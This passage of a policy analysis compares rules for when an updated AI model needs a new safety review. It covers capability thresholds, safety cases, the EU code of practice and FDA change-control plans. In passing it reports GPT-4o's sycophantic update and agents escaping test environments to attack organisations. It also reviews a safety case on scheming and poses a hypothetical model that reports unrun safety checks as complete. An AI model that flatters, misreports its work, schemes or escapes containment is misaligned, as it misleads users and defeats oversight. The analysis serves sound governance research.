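Several disputes over missing safety documents have depended on how a company classified its own model. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It told critics that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate system card. That month, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its Preparedness findings "with each frontier model release". The two statements can both be true because OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models.

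Google faced similar complaints that spring, after it made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available before publishing a model card, its name for much the same document. Google answered that the early release was experimental, and it published a card some weeks later. Calling the model experimental let Google delay the card, even though a model that anyone can try is much the same to users as a finished one.

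In early 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken Senate Bill 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, a level for which the framework lists safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The framework's list of safeguards contains no such limit, but the description of the risk next to it does mention High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

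In this last case the capability test worked, in that OpenAI acknowledged that the model had reached a higher level, but there was disagreement over what that level required. A capability threshold can specify precisely when a company must act and still let the company decide, shortly before a launch, how much it has to do.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of an update to a deployed model involved no obvious gain in dangerous capability. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model praised poor ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

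OpenAI later explained that it had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In the company's early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

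The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

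Complaints spread within days. OpenAI first edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery, and then restored the previous version of the model. It also promised to change its launch approvals so that behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when test scores were good. OpenAI said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, let some users try updates early and announce even subtle changes.

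A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would not have required a review of this update to GPT-4o. Nothing suggests that the update made the model better at biology or hacking. Its effects also fell outside the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI limits to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI studies its models' effects on emotional well-being outside that framework.

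Defenders of capability thresholds can fairly reply that the thresholds are meant to prevent catastrophes, not to catch flattery. But then a company needs another threshold for reviewing changes that could cause other problems. OpenAI had a separate review process in April 2025, but it relied on tests that didn't measure flattery.

The case is also relevant to catastrophic risk, though less directly. Several changes that each looked harmless combined to shift how the model tended to behave, and the usual scores did not show it. The same could happen to a model already capable of serious harm, which might start to deceive people or ignore instructions. One incident can't show how often this happens, and the account of its causes is OpenAI's own, but it is enough to show that a model's behaviour can change even when its scores are good and its capabilities are stable.

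### The four test cases

None of the four companies would require a full review of the hotfix for garbled dates, provided it did not raise dangerous capabilities. Google might still run its short capability check, since the fix involves post-training. The check would probably catch a surprising gain in skill. But if the fix had made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, a general benchmark would probably not show it.

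Capability tests reveal little about whether the safety patch works. OpenAI runs its tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. Meta typically tests a version without its safety measures. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it removes the behaviour that the patch changes. The tests would give much the same result whether the patch worked, did nothing or made the jailbreak easier. Urgent repairs can therefore go out quickly under this rule, because it does not trigger a review of them. OpenAI does promise to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working, but in practice this may happen only after someone has got past them.

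The system prompt update, which tells an agent to finish tasks without asking for confirmation, involves no training run and so would not prompt Google's check. It might raise the agent's score on long tasks, because an agent that stops to ask a question can fail a test if nobody is there to answer. But good evaluators will already have tested the model with instructions that bring out its best performance, so they would see nothing new. Meta's rules come closest to covering the change, since they count agent software and added affordances, but the update only makes the agent more likely to use the tools and permissions it already has.

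Exempting the distilled replacement under a capability threshold is reasonable if the developer approved the original because it could not do serious harm. But if the developer was relying on the original's refusals, it can't assume the replacement is safe too, since the replacement learned its refusals separately and may have learned them badly. Google's two-part test applies only to later versions of an existing model, so whether it covers the replacement also depends on what Google calls it.

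## Thresholds set by whether the safety justification still holds

A developer can also decide whether a changed model needs a new review by checking whether the reasons for the last approval still hold. If the change has undermined any of them, the model needs a new review, even if it is no more capable than before. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a detailed rule of this kind.

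### The case for testing the argument

Engineers call a fully written-out safety justification a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In nuclear power, rail and the petrochemical industry, regulators must approve a safety case before they license a facility. A safety case states its scope, which covers the system, who can use it, the safeguards around it and the assumptions behind the argument. If a change takes the system outside this scope, the safety case no longer supports the approval, even if nobody has shown that the system is now dangerous.

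Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The developer argues that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The argument allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and for further training with up to 10 percent of the original compute. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer must write a new safety case. A threshold based on compute or time can therefore be one assumption within a wider safety argument.

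This approach is attractive mainly because the safety argument can rest on a model's propensities, tools and users as well as its capabilities. It can also reveal changes that are harmful only in combination. Suppose a developer approves a model on the condition that no more than 0.5 percent of harmful requests get a harmful answer. The model answers 2 percent of these requests, and a separate filter stops 90 percent of the answers, so 0.2 percent of harmful requests get a harmful answer (0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002). The developer then fine-tunes the model and switches to a cheaper filter.

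| Configuration | Harmful requests the model answers | Answers the filter stops | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed version | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tune only | 4% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Cheaper filter only | 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Both changes | 4% | 80% | 0.8% |

Either change alone stays within the limit, but the two together exceed it. A capability test would not detect either change. A developer who assessed each change against the original configuration would release both, but would stop at the second after recalculating the whole argument for the current configuration. Real safety cases are rarely as simple as a single multiplication, but the same recalculation works for any argument whose steps depend on each other.

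### The EU code's rule

The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models in the systemic-risk class. Before putting such a model on the EU market, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the signatory explains in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer therefore sets part of its own review threshold at approval, when it may not yet know which updates it will want to release.

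After that, the developer runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power per answer or affordances. The tests need not meet the standards of a full evaluation. Together with user feedback and incident reports, they help the developer notice unintended changes and decide whether to assess the model more thoroughly.

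The central test is in Measure 7.6. A developer must redo its risk assessment and update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed in its report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
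- The ways in which people use the model or build it into other systems have changed materially or will do so.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment is materially inaccurate, for instance because evaluation methods have greatly improved.

The last two can require a new assessment of a model that nobody has changed. Under this wording, other developers with similar models may also have had grounds to revisit their justifications when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

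If a deliberate change to the model makes an update necessary, the developer must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change on the EU market. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time". The assessment has four steps: identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and start again. Developers may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. Unlike the one-third compute rule for outside modifiers, this duty can apply to a change that takes very little training.

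For its most capable models on the market, a developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The developer can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk. Because the exemption for unchanged models does not contain the word "materially", a series of small updates, none material by itself, should still lead to a new assessment within six months. Less capable models have no such deadline, even if far more people use them.

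Whether a change triggers a new review under this rule depends on the argument behind the approval. The code requires developers to define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities and lets them include propensities too. If a developer accepts a model's risks only because its capabilities are below a certain tier, a change in propensity may not affect that argument, in which case the rule catches little more than a capability threshold would.

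### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the code reduces the work for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one, called a safe reference model. The reference model must have completed the full assessment with acceptable results, and the AI Office must have its report, unless the model was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. In either case, the developer must know enough about the reference model's design, behaviour and safeguards, and have no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

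The new model qualifies, for a given systemic risk, if it meets three criteria:

- **Risk scenarios:** after identifying the new model's risks, the developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could occur.
- **Benchmarks:** the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. The developer may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
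- **Known differences:** the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has materially increased.

The developer must add a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty about the benchmarks and the known differences, but the code does not specify the margin's size. For example, if a benchmark's results vary by two points from run to run, a cautious developer might require the new model to score at least two points below the reference.

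A model that qualifies no longer needs independent external evaluation for the risk in question, and the developer no longer has to give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the developer also doesn't have to provide the six-monthly update or publish a summary of the Model Report. The developer must still assess a new model itself before putting it on the market and respond if something undermines the justification. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped.

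The distilled replacement could qualify for this exemption even if its behaviour had become less safe. Suppose it scores slightly below the original on every benchmark, but has started to report safety checks as complete when it has not run them. It clearly meets the benchmark criterion. It should fail the criterion on known differences if the false reports could materially increase a systemic risk, as they might if the model helps to monitor other AI systems. But that criterion applies only if the developer knows about the false reports, and the only tests the exemption specifically requires are tests of capability. A developer can therefore keep the exemption by not looking for changes in behaviour that might end it.

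The code offers some protection. The developer's own assessment may include tests of propensity, and the safety margin should count against a developer with little evidence about how the new model behaves. Distillation can also pass propensities from one model to another, which gives the developer a reason to look for them. However, the code specifies evaluations of "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so a developer can argue that capability tests are enough. The exemption also removes the outside evaluators who might have found problems the developer missed. Requiring developers to compare the two models on behaviour as well as capability would close much of the gap.

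When a full assessment is due also depends on whether the developer presents the replacement as a new model. A new model needs one before it goes on the market, while a new version of an existing model needs one only if the change materially undermines the existing justification, or when the next six-monthly update is due. The code counts versions fine-tuned for different purposes as versions of the same model, but does not mention distillation.

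### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case can go out of date without anyone noticing. Cârlan and colleagues have proposed "dynamic safety cases" to prevent this. As *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proposal, developers would link the claims in a safety case to live measurements called safety performance indicators, and a partly automated system would help them revise the case as those measurements changed.

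In the filter example above, one claim would be that the filter stops at least 90 percent of harmful answers, and the indicator would be its success rate on a fresh sample each week. A fall to 80 percent would flag the claim and every conclusion that depends on it. The developer would then rely much less on somebody remembering to ask whether the argument still holds. This would work only for claims the developer can measure continuously, and a claim such as "the model does not deceive its operators" is much harder to measure than a filter's success rate.

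Lee and colleagues add that many businesses build on a model that another company controls. The supplier can change the model without notice, so a business may not know that its safety case no longer holds. A live indicator could at least alert the business to unannounced changes in the model's behaviour.

The safety case also has to be clear about what it covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). They could not tell whether the argument covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards, and they found no explanation of what would happen when the model was updated. Google DeepMind extended the argument to "immediate successors"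 within four months, a limit the reviewers criticised as informal and not tied to anything measurable.

The reviewers considered the time limit especially risky because the argument relied on the model being poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation. Some of the skills behind both, such as planning and modelling what other people think, also make a product more useful, so the developer would be working to improve abilities that the argument assumed were weak. The reviewers recommended that a safety case specify the model version, setting and capability levels for which it holds, and list the events that require a reassessment, including model updates.

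They also disputed one of the argument's premises, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024, a single faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. If only changes trigger a review, a premise that was wrong from the start will not trigger one. The EU code partly addresses this by treating new evidence that an assessment was inaccurate as grounds for an update.

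OpenAI has adopted part of the approach. In its Frontier Governance Framework, it commits to documenting why a model's systemic risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Its internal Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts advise on both. OpenAI does not promise to publish the conditions for each model, so the public may not be able to tell when one has been met.

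OpenAI's rules for updating its reports are also looser than the code's. Every six months, the company decides whether its most capable models need an updated report, and they don't if their "capabilities have not materially changed". Under the code, a developer can skip the update only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are all unchanged, with no exception for immaterial changes. Under OpenAI's wording, a model that had become more deceptive but no more capable could miss its six-monthly update. OpenAI's document is a public summary of a fuller framework for the EU, which may follow the code more closely.

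### Who decides what is "material"

The main objection to the code's rule is that the developer applies it. The code never defines "material", and the company that decides whether an update has undermined the justification also employs the team that wants to release it. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers also choose how much risk is acceptable. CSET sees some protection in requiring developers to set these limits in advance, because they cannot then easily relax them just before a launch. But a limit set in advance does not help if the developer decides that an update is too minor to check against it.

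The drafters reply mostly indirectly. The code's opening principles require signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A developer who reads "material" narrowly to avoid an assessment would go against that principle. The code also requires developers to keep records of key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. In a statement published with the chapter, its chairs asked the AI Office to issue continuing guidance and called for the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

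This reply depends on a regulator with enough staff to check the developers' decisions. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, barely a third of what the chairs wanted. The public can check little itself, since developers publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

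Most of the leading Western developers have accepted the rule. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek is not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the AI Act, but have to show their compliance in some other way.

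The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Since 10 August, an EU implementing regulation (hosted online by the Future of Life Institute as the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026) has governed how the Commission can obtain access to a model, appoint independent experts and run proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission could therefore test an updated model itself if it doubted a developer's judgement. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

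The AI Office soon began making formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first of these to 24 August. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). That month, OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about incidents in which their agents escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations.

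Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during testing. These cases may clarify how thoroughly a company must assess risk before release. They do not appear to concern an update that a developer wrongly classed as immaterial, so the rule's most disputed word is still untested.

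### The other three test cases

The engineers who make the hotfix for garbled dates have no reason to think it undermines the safety justification, so under the code they can release it without a full assessment. If the hotfix has a hidden side effect, such as fewer refusals, the light evaluations could reveal it, provided that the developer's trigger points include small fine-tunes and the tests cover refusals. But the developer could choose trigger points that miss the hotfix, and the side effect might then go unnoticed until the next six-monthly update or an incident.

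The safety patch is harder to classify. If the approval relied on the model's refusals, the published jailbreak may already have undermined the justification, and the developer has a reasonable time to reassess. The patch is meant to restore that justification, so the developer could release it at once and say that the jailbreak triggered the update. But the patch is also a deliberate change to the model's propensities. If that change is itself material, the assessment must come before the release. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, although the developer can reuse earlier work. A strict reading could therefore leave the jailbreak usable for about a month.

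This approach handles the system prompt update better than thresholds based on compute or capability do. The Model Report must include the system prompt, and the code lists the level of human oversight as a source of systemic risk. Telling an agent to stop asking for confirmation changes both. If the developer approved the agent partly because a person would confirm each important action, the new instruction removes a premise of the safety justification, and the developer should reassess the agent before release. If the justification never mentioned confirmation, the developer could more easily treat the instruction as a routine edit.

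## Changes approved in advance, as for medical devices

Medical device makers have long had to judge which changes are too minor to report. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves the first decision to the manufacturer but publishes detailed guidance on how to make it. Since the end of 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve a list of future changes together with the tests each must pass. The manufacturer can then release those changes without another submission.

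### When a cleared device needs a new submission

Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect" the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. The manufacturer can't sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

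Because of the word "could", a change may need a submission even if nobody expects it to do harm. A large improvement counts as a significant effect too. The regulation does not define "significantly", and the FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted the word differently.

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which is not binding, breaks the decision into steps. The manufacturer first considers its own intentions. If it means the change to affect safety or effectiveness significantly, for instance by reducing a known risk, it probably needs a new 510(k). Otherwise it works through four questions:

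1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, it probably needs no submission.
2. Does the change only return the device to the specification of the last cleared version? If so, it probably needs no submission either.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, it probably needs a new 510(k).
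4. Could the change significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use? If so, it probably needs a new 510(k).

One example in the guidance is a surgical robot that stops when its position sensors disagree. The manufacturer widens the permitted movement at the tip of the instrument to reduce false alarms, and concludes from its own analysis that the new limit is safe. The manufacturer still has to submit a new 510(k), because it has altered a safeguard against serious harm.

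A manufacturer that decides not to file must confirm the decision with routine tests, and if a result is unexpected, it must go through the guidance's questions again. Good results do not remove the need to file for a change that could significantly affect safety. If the manufacturer cannot estimate how likely a software failure is to cause harm, the guidance recommends judging the risk by the severity of the harm alone.

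The manufacturer must compare a changed device with the most recently cleared version, even if it has made many unreported changes since then. In an earlier notice, the FDA said the test applies to a change or "the sum of the incremental changes". The manufacturer must also assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, shows why both assessments are necessary.

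If the manufacturer concludes that it needs no new 510(k), it explains why in a memo that it keeps in its own records. The industry calls this memo a "letter to file". An FDA investigator can ask to see it, and the next 510(k) should describe earlier changes of a kind that the original submission covered. Until then, the FDA may not know that the manufacturer made a decision.

### The Olympus duodenoscope

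A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass through the mouth to drain blocked bile and pancreatic ducts. A movable part at the tip, the elevator, guides instruments. In its TJF-Q180V model, Olympus sealed the channel around the elevator's wire to keep contamination out. The company began selling this model in the United States in 2010 without a new 510(k) because it had concluded that the redesign did not need one.

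In January 2016, Democratic staff of the Senate's health committee published *Preventable Tragedies*, a report on the infections that followed. The staff linked closed-channel duodenoscopes to at least 25 incidents of antibiotic-resistant infection between 2012 and spring 2015, in which at least 250 patients worldwide fell ill, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *FDA Document Suggests Higher Number of Duodenoscope Incidents Than Previously Reported* (2016). The House committee had since obtained an FDA document suggesting that there were more incidents. The Senate staff also found that Olympus learned of a contamination risk from a Dutch investigation in 2012 but did not warn American hospitals at the time. Olympus did not agree with all of the report's conclusions, according to the trade publication MD+DI.

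Olympus sold the redesigned device without a clearance. The FDA later rejected the company's classification and required a 510(k), and in January 2016 it cleared a version with a modified seal. The link between closed-channel scopes and the outbreaks is well documented.

It is much less certain that sealing the channel caused the infections. The elevator is hard to disinfect in any duodenoscope, and other manufacturers' scopes also spread infections. The outbreaks came after the closed-channel design was introduced, which is some evidence against the design, but the spread of resistant bacteria could also have made contamination easier to notice. The record also does not show that an FDA review in 2010 would have found the problem, since reviewers would have relied heavily on Olympus's own cleaning tests and the problem emerged in hospitals.

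The case is therefore stronger evidence about letting companies classify their own changes than about the value of review. Olympus decided that no submission was necessary, so the FDA had no occasion to ask how the sealed channel affected cleaning. Without a submission, nobody outside the company knew of that decision or could correct it before the device was in use.

### Plans for future changes

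A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA decide on some future changes to a device during the original review. Congress gave these plans a statutory basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change that would otherwise need a new submission does not need one if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan for devices that use AI. The first lists the planned modifications and the performance expected after each one. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and which test results count as a pass. The third, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the tests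 will control those risks. Each modification must correspond to a specific test in the protocol.

Suppose a manufacturer expects to retrain a device on scans from a new make of scanner. The plan would name that change, specify which scans will be used for training and which for testing, and set a minimum accuracy. If the retrained device reaches that accuracy and the manufacturer has followed the rest of the plan, the manufacturer can release the update and record it internally. If the device falls short, the manufacturer can keep the old version or make a new submission.

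The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes in a plan. Better accuracy on the same kind of data, compatibility with new equipment and some extra inputs may qualify. A plan cannot change the device's intended use, and the FDA thinks most changes to the medical conditions or patients the device is meant for would also be too hard to assess in advance. Changing the plan will generally require a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek a court order or seize the product.

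The plan also limits drift. A competitor that later seeks clearance by comparing its product with the device must use the version from before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the modified version. But when the original manufacturer makes another submission, the FDA does not intend to re-examine whether earlier updates under the plan were adequate. It relies instead on the protocol it approved and on the manufacturer's records.

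The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August, is the current version for AI-enabled devices and keeps the same three parts. The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) would extend the approach to devices in general but was still a draft in May 2026. IMDRF (2025), from the international forum of device regulators, describes plans with the same structure.

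### Uptake and early results

Most manufacturers have not used these plans. Of the 168 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7 percent) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. The FDA did not finish its AI guidance until December of that year, so the share may have risen since.

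There is less evidence on how updated devices perform. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Version 1 used only CT scans. Version 2 added a second model that also used age, sex and lung capacity, and the software still used version 1 when those details were missing.

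The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity, the share of those 83 that the software identified, rose from 41.0 to 44.6 percent. Specificity, the share of the other patients it correctly ruled out, rose from 86.6 to 88.0 percent. These gains amount to three more cases found and three fewer false alarms, and neither was statistically significant.

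The protocol required version 2 to meet the same overall targets as the original device, a sensitivity above 30 percent and a specificity above 80 percent. Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, which meant ruling out a drop of ten percentage points or more. It passed comfortably on sensitivity, where the 95 percent confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, but an update that was truly a few points worse might also have passed. A manufacturer that compared each update with the previous version could therefore lose several points each time, until an update missed the fixed targets. Fibresolve's developer avoided this by comparing version 2 with the version that the FDA had authorised.

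The study shows that a manufacturer can carry out a planned update and check it against known diagnoses. It provides little evidence of how often plans prevent harm. The manufacturer's staff helped write the study, which reused the patients from the original trial. If the company tests many later versions on the same 300 people, it may choose versions that happen to work well for that group.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU

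The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements. A system that undergoes a "substantial modification" is legally a new system, so it needs a new assessment.

Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) excludes changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented.

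CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, points out that providers can choose how much to include in the first assessment. A broader assessment covers more later updates. The US has stricter approval rules for medical devices, because the FDA must authorise the manufacturer's plan for changes. Under the AI Act, the providers of many high-risk systems, including most hiring tools, carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

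Even a well-planned change to one AI system can cause problems in others that rely on it. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital in which one AI system rates patients' surgical risk and others use the rating to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate. The other systems, though unchanged, may then perform worse because the new ratings differ from those used to validate them.

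CERRE wants to keep routine updates outside the rule, possibly with a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial change. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which were among the members that gave support or input to the series, would all benefit from fewer reassessments. The periodic check would still fill a gap, since the definition doesn't specify how to count successive changes.

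These rules do not apply yet. This year's Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

### A short plan for a language model

A developer could write a similar plan for a language model. The example below covers fixes like the hotfix for garbled dates, and its limits are illustrative.

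| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Fine-tunes that correct how the model writes dates, numbers and addresses in forms. Each uses at most 10,000 checked examples. Tools, permissions, filters and the system prompt stay the same. The plan expires after ten releases or six months. |
| Test protocol | Errors must fall by half on forms kept out of training. On a hidden set of harmful requests, the developer must be 95 percent confident that the rate of harmful answers is less than one percentage point above that of the last reviewed version. Tests of dangerous capabilities and of unauthorised actions by agents have their own limits. |
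| Impact assessment | Training may weaken refusals or teach the model to invent missing dates, and customers' software may depend on the old format. The developer tries each version on 1 percent of users for three days and keeps the old version ready to restore. |

The limit on harmful answers determines how many requests the developer needs. Suppose the reviewed version answers 2 percent of them and the fine-tune changes nothing. For the new version to have an 80 percent chance of passing, the number of requests must be about

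n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 2,400.

The first two numbers come from the required confidence and the desired chance of passing, and 0.01 is the permitted increase. The formula treats the two versions' results as independent, but running both on the same requests usually reduces the number of requests needed. Running a few thousand automated requests takes little work compared with a full review.

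The plan should also cap the number of attempts and require the developer to record every failure. A version exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developer trains 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. An outside evaluator could hold the hidden requests and replace them regularly.

Someone would also have to approve the plan. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to list the conditions under which a model's safety justification would fail, and a developer could add to the same report the changes under which it expects the justification to hold. But the code doesn't require developers to get the AI Office's approval before a release, so at present a developer would have to rely on its own board or an outside body to approve the plan.

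### Models without a fixed purpose

Fibresolve answers one question about one group of diseases, so its developer can check whether an update has made its answers worse by testing it on a panel of patients with known diagnoses. A language model writes code, discusses illness and operates software for people its developer doesn't know. Critics of approving changes to such models in advance can argue that no protocol could test everything a fine-tune might affect. CERRE makes the related legal point that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment defining their purpose, and so no assessed baseline for judging a modification.

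Defenders of advance approval can reply that a plan needs to limit only the change, not everything the model does. The FDA asks that a plan cover a few specific modifications. A developer could seek approval for form corrections but not for new reasoning methods or tools, and the ordinary threshold would still apply to every other change. A company that builds a hiring tool on a language model also has a defined purpose to test against, even if the underlying model has none.

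A plan approved in advance works for changes that mainly affect the behaviour they target. The case for one is weaker for fine-tunes, because training a model to write dates correctly, for example, adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks. The FDA recognises a similar problem in ordinary software and considers unintended effects less likely when the code has clearly separated modules. A neural network's weights have no such boundaries. If experiments show that small, harmless-looking fine-tunes often change behaviour in unrelated areas, a plan for them will need broad tests and may save little work. The case for a plan is much stronger for changes outside the weights, such as moving to new servers with the same model and settings.

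### The four test cases

Under the FDA's questions, the hotfix for garbled dates probably needs only an internal memo, since it restores the model's intended behaviour. In a very similar example from the guidance, a device cuts off patients' barcode numbers after an invalid character, and the manufacturer can fix it without a new 510(k). The sample plan is stricter because it requires tests of refusals and other behaviour before each release, which seems the better rule for a fine-tune.

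The safety patch fares worse because it is meant to reduce a known risk, and changes with that aim usually lead to a new 510(k), although the FDA treats pure security patches more leniently. A plan approved in advance could solve much of this problem. It could allow fine-tunes against newly published jailbreaks, provided that each fine-tune blocks the attack, leaves other refusals intact and does not increase refusals of legitimate requests by more than a set amount. The developer could then release the patch as soon as it passed the tests.

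The system prompt update would need a new review. Telling the agent not to stop for confirmation removes a safeguard, much as the surgical robot's manufacturer loosened one. Under the third question, the update needs a review if the agent can cause serious harm. The sample plan also excludes the update, because it keeps the system prompt fixed. So a rule written for hardware and conventional software handles this change better than the compute and capability thresholds do.

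The distilled replacement is too large a change for a narrow plan. The FDA warns that a complete rewrite of a device's core algorithm may need a new submission even if the performance claims and risks appear the same, because it can affect performance indirectly. A distilled model with new weights is a similar case, so equal benchmark scores would not rule out a new review. The EU's rule for high-risk systems is more flexible. A provider might argue that it had foreseen a change of underlying model in its first assessment, and whether that argument succeeded would depend on how specifically the assessment described the replacement and the tests it had to pass.

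## Review of every change

Under the strictest threshold, an approval covers one exact version and configuration of a model. Any change voids the approval until someone other than the change's author has reviewed it. Nobody has to decide whether a change is "material" or "significant" enough for review, because every change is reviewed. American regulators of voting systems and gambling machines apply rules close to this one.

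### The case for approving an exact version

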